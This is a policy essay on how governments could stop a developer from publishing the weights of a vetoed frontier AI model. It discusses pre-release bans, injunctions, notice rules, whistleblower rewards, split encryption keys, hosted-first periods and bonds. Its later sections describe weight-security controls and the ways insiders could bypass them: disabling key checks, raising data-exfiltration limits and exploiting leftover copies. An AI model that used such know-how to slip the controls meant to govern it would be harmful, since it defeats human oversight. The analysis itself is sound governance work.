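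The state can still forbid domestic companies to host the model, buy access to it or process payments for it. These companies have assets to lose, so they are more likely than the developer to obey. The state can also ask app stores to block the developer's app. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act required both companies to review the report and decide whether to block the app.

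If the developer won't block users, the state can order internet providers to do so. That would stop most casual users from reaching a hosted model, but determined users could use a VPN. Fining individual users, as Brazil threatened to do, would burden many harmless people and might miss the dangerous ones. The state could also seize payments that domestic customers owe the developer, which might recover part of a fine if the model is popular with businesses.

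Countries with important chip or cloud industries can do more. The United States, for example, can restrict exports of advanced chips to a foreign developer and forbid American cloud companies to serve it. Those restrictions would mainly slow work on the next model, since the developer already has the hardware to run the current one. They could also encourage the developer to buy from other suppliers, which would weaken the threat of restrictions next time.

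For most countries, the best chance of stopping the model at its source is to persuade the developer's home government to act. That government can send officials to the company's offices, order its cloud hosts to shut the model down, and jail its executives for contempt. It may refuse if it considers the model safe or sees the developer as a national asset.

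## What must be in place before release?

In case W, enforcement has to succeed before the upload starts because, as NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out, a developer can't rescind access to published weights. By then the law must already forbid the release, and someone outside the company must either know about the plan or be able to block it. If the developer is too poor for a fine to deter it, a third party should also be holding the money to pay the fine.

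### A ban already in force

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can generally release a dangerous model lawfully until the Commerce Secretary issues an order about it. An automatic bar makes release illegal unless the developer has first met some condition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, allows developers to deploy a model only if they join its testing program and supply the requested information. "Deploy" includes open-source release, so a developer that published weights without complying would immediately break the law.

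A veto statute could forbid the release of any frontier model that the committee hasn't cleared. This deals with relabelling better than a ban on vetoed models does, because a vetoed model renamed "Model 5.1" still wouldn't be on the list of cleared models. Model-sharing sites and cloud companies could check that list without waiting for a notice.

Requiring the committee's clearance before release also avoids arguments about definitions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in September 2026, that would ban the release of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to accelerate AI research. A developer could argue for months about whether its model fits that definition, but not about whether the committee cleared it.

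The statute also has to settle what happens if the committee misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a plan for mandatory testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the center couldn't block a release and developers could ship if it didn't finish in time. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the center's staffing. A developer expecting a veto could also make the committee miss its deadline by answering questions slowly. One solution is to let the developer open hosted access, but not publish the weights, when the committee is late, since the state can end hosted access later.

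An automatic bar doesn't physically stop a developer from releasing a model. The European Commission treated Illumina's merger as automatically barred, and Illumina completed it anyway. The bar also lacks the force of a court order, so a developer could release the model first and challenge the veto afterwards.

US bankruptcy law has a stronger version. When a company files for bankruptcy, its creditors must immediately stop trying to collect, even though no judge has ordered it, and courts can punish deliberate violations as contempt. But creditors who keep collecting are interfering with a case already before a court, and a judge might not give a company committee's decision the same status. The enforcer would be safer taking every veto to court within a few days, which the free-speech cases may require anyway. If the judge confirms the veto with an injunction, a developer that later publishes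 the weights is in contempt from the first upload.

### Suing before the upload

Without such an injunction, the enforcer has to persuade a judge that a release is coming. The FTC's main statute, for example, lets it seek an injunction against a company that is violating the law or is "about to" violate it. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the FTC sued a drug company over conduct that had ended about five years earlier. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal and rejected the FTC's argument that a reasonable likelihood of repetition was enough.

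Under that standard, a chief executive's complaints about the committee wouldn't prove much. The enforcer would need evidence of a specific plan, such as a launch date, a board resolution or a page prepared on a download site. Outsiders may have this evidence too, because developers that publish weights often give hosting companies and software projects early access so that the model works on the first day. A legislature could make the proof easier by treating any transfer of vetoed weights out of the developer's secured servers as evidence that a release is imminent.

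There is a good argument for accepting fairly modest proof, because an order against publishing the weights barely burdens a developer that doesn't intend to publish them.

The lawsuit could also trigger the release, because a developer that hears about it might upload the weights before the hearing. To stop someone from spreading a trade secret, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge, in extraordinary circumstances, order the seizure of property without warning the other side. The judge must then hold a hearing within seven days. A veto statute could similarly let a judge order the developer's cloud host to block the transfer before the developer learns of the case. This wouldn't work against a developer that owns its data centers.

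### Learning about the plan in time

The law could require the developer to give advance notice of a release. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a draft U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The provider would also have to register the model. With that much notice, an enforcer could compare the files with those of vetoed models and still have time to go to court. The government's copy could later help prove which model the developer released, though keeping another copy would also increase the risk of theft.

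The draft's penalties suit only hosted models. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, which the hypothetical developer earns in about 80 seconds. It applies only while a model "controlled by that person" is available, and a developer could argue that it no longer controls weights it has published. Before suing, the attorney general must also give the provider seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model from commerce, but the provider cannot do this in case W. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills in the Senate.

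A defiant developer might not give notice. Earlier disclosure would help, because a developer that still hopes for clearance has little reason to hide its model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a nonprofit worried about superintelligence, suggests requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

Outside auditors could also warn the enforcer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed auditor with access to their records at any time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. That is far too long, because a developer can upload a model in an afternoon. The duty also doesn't cover a plan to defy a veto, and it applies only at companies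 with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A veto statute could require auditors at every frontier developer to report such a plan immediately.

### Protecting employees who report it

Employees are the most likely to know the date of a planned release, but they may have a lot to lose by reporting it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper also points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks AI researchers worry about aren't illegal yet. A veto statute would remove much of this difficulty, because the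 planned release would be illegal.

California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the act, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents are clearly protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, and that danger must meet the same casualty or damage threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Contractors aren't covered, although developers often hire them to test models. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

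The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to the board. This channel is much too slow to stop an upload planned for the same night, and its board reports could warn directors who had approved the release. A veto statute needs a direct line to the enforcer, staffed at all hours.

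The section of California's labor code reproduced by Counsel Stack forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop these specially protected employees from going to the authorities. A later part of the section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, keeps an injunction protecting a whistleblower in force while the employer appeals. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is probably the larger threat to the developer. California law also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute, which would cover an engineer who refused to upload vetoed weights.

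A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to contractors and former employees. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

A reward might persuade employees to report when legal protection alone wouldn't. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Ten percent of a $1.6 billion penalty would be $160 million, many times what Kokotajlo risked. But if a report stops the release, there is no penalty to share, so an employee could earn more by waiting until after the upload. The statute should instead provide a fixed award, perhaps $10 million, for a report that prevents a release, and nothing for anyone who knew beforehand and stayed silent.

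None of this helps if a founder with access to the weights uploads them alone.

### Requiring a second key

The committee wouldn't have to rely on a warning if management couldn't release the model alone. Weights suit this kind of control because they can be centralized on secured servers, whereas research ideas leak through conversations and documents, according to RAND, an American research organization. In its guidance on security controls, RAND recommends encrypting the weights and limiting access to authorized staff according to their roles.

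The developer could encrypt the weights with a key that no one person holds. Adi Shamir described the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Let the key be a number s, choose a second number a at random, and draw the line:

f(x) = s + ax

Management receives the point f(1), and a committee representative receives f(2). Together they can recover the key, because s = 2f(1) − f(2). For example, if s is 7 and a is 5, the two shares are 12 and 17, and 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. In practice the arithmetic uses very large numbers and wraps around at a fixed prime, so one share alone reveals nothing about the key. A court-appointed custodian could hold a third point, f(3), in case the committee loses its share or a court overturns the veto, since any two of the three shares would unlock the files.

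This protects only stored files. The developer has to decrypt the model to run it, and has to run it for the committee to test it. The servers that run it therefore need a limit on how fast data can leave them. At 10 megabits per second, a 1.4-terabyte model like Kimi K3 would take about 13 days to copy out, which gives the committee's agent time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced two-person authorization for access to weights and restrictions on the outward flow of data. For hosted release, the developer's public servers could be configured to run only models that carry the committee's digital signature.

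Two-person rules usually protect an organization from one of its own members. In a US nuclear missile launch center, two officers have to turn keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. But both officers obey the same chain of command. If an AI developer's management appoints both approvers, the rule can stop a rogue engineer but not a chief executive who orders the release.

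A closer comparison is the electronic lock that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s. Soldiers who had a weapon still couldn't arm it without a code from elsewhere. Even that protection depends on who sets the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force long kept a similar code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros to avoid slowing a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

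A second key doesn't help if management controls the system that checks it. An administrator acting on orders could switch off the check, add another approver or raise the data limit. The committee's agent should therefore control these settings. A cloud host might be able to do this if it has no share in the revenue from the release.

Other copies of the weights are a further weakness. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND warns about backups, checkpoints left over from training and temporary copies that researchers forget to delete. It also notes that systems requiring several approvals often have an emergency bypass. The report is mainly about theft. A summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report, is also titled *Securing AI Model Weights* and counts 38 kinds of attack. Executives planning to release a model despite a veto would have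 an easier task than most thieves, because they can order staff to tell them where the copies are.

The controls would also slow research, and someone would have to be available day and night to approve urgent work. A legislature could discourage bypasses by making them a crime. Crowell & Moring mention a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, that would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards.

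### Hosting the model before publishing it

A hosted-first rule would require the developer to serve a model from its own or a partner's servers for a set period, perhaps six months, before publishing the weights. If the developer launched a vetoed model but respected the waiting period, case W would become case H, and the state would have that long to shut the model down. Even without a veto, the committee would see how people misused the model before publishing the weights made the release irreversible.

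Some developers already release models in stages. xAI opened access to Grok-1 in November 2023 and published its weights the following March. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which Lawfare describes, was a similar first stage. But both companies did this voluntarily. A developer willing to defy a veto might also ignore the hosted period, so the rule needs the second key as a backup. The rule is still useful because a sharing site could reject any new frontier model that hadn't completed its hosted period, without judging whether the model was dangerous.

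Hosting a model also reveals only some of the risks, because the safeguards normally stay in place. Before approving publication, the committee should have testers fine-tune the model on secured servers to find out what it can do without those safeguards.

Most companies that can train a frontier model could afford basic hosting. A server at $50 an hour would cost about $220,000 over six months, though serving many users would cost far more. The delay would be a bigger drawback than the expense. Open models already trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's measure, and waiting another six months would widen the gap to about ten.

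### Collecting the money in advance

A bond addresses the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer can't pay the full penalty, by securing the money before the developer can release anything. Suppose a developer has $200 million in assets, but deterring it requires a $1.6 billion penalty. That developer could still plausibly train a frontier model. A training run at the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at 40 percent of their top speed, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

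The state could collect at most $200 million, so the shortfall is:

$1.6 billion − $0.2 billion = $1.4 billion

A $1.4 billion bond would cover this gap only if the state could also seize everything the developer owns. Since lenders and suppliers are usually paid before fines in a liquidation, the bond should cover the whole $1.6 billion.

The developer can't deposit eight times its assets, so somebody else has to provide the money. The table shows who would bear the loss if the developer released the model despite a veto.

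| Source of the money | State collects | Developer loses | Others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | At most $200 million | At most $200 million | Nothing |
| Surety bond | $1.6 billion | At most $200 million, plus premiums | The surety loses at least $1.4 billion |
| Investors' money in escrow | $1.6 billion | Nothing, unless the investors can reclaim it | The investors lose up to $1.6 billion |

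A surety is a company that promises to pay the state and then tries to recover the money from the developer. If the surety put the chance of defiance at 2 percent a year and expected to recover $200 million, its expected loss would be $28 million a year. The premium would have to exceed that, which is a lot for a developer worth $200 million. More importantly, the executives would still be risking only the developer's own assets. The bond guarantees that the state gets paid, but it deters a release only if the surety can block it, perhaps by holding the second key.

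Investors who put their own money in escrow have a stronger reason to control management, and they often have the votes to do it. Tying up $1.6 billion for six months would cost them $48 million if the escrow account paid 4 percent and they could earn 10 percent elsewhere.

Any money the developer pledges before release has to be backed by more than its own promise to pay. US coal companies must post bonds to pay for restoring the land they mine, but states let some large companies promise to pay instead, based on their own financial strength. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had about $411 million of these promises outstanding in Wyoming, and the state negotiated a priority claim for only $61 million.

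A developer that has already decided to defy a veto won't post a bond, so the law could require the bond before training and forbid cloud companies to start a frontier-scale training run without proof of it. The money would stay in escrow until a court decided whether the developer had defied the veto.

### Mistaken vetoes, small developers and open research

These arrangements make a mistaken committee more powerful. Under a law that relies on fines, a developer that is certain its model is safe can release it and accept the penalty, but a second key removes that option. If the model would have earned an extra $11 million a day, each month of a mistaken veto would cost the developer about $330 million. Committee members might also withhold approval to win an argument about something else. The committee should therefore have to give written reasons for every refusal, and the developer needs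 a fast appeal. If the developer wins, the court can direct the custodian to unlock the weights with management. The developer would still lose weeks of revenue, a serious cost but probably an acceptable one, because nobody could recall the weights after release.

Small developers would find the bond hardest to afford. Exempting developers with low revenue would defeat the bond's purpose, so the duties should depend on the model, not the company's revenue. A small company could also choose to let an independent custodian hold the second key. It would then be much less able to defy a veto, so the state could accept a far smaller bond. Public money could pay for the custodian.

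A veto or a six-month wait would also hurt open research, because scientists who study a model's internal workings need its weights and wouldn't be able to download them. They could run experiments on the developer's secured servers, preferably with a public body deciding who gets access so that the developer couldn't exclude its critics. But they would have less freedom than with their own copies. Most open models are well below the frontier and wouldn't be affected.

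The objection that foreign developers would keep publishing is harder to answer. An American hosted-first rule wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.AI in China, so American researchers might build on Chinese weights while they waited for domestic ones. The rule would still stop a US developer from publishing something more dangerous than existing open models, but it would gain less time as foreign models caught up.
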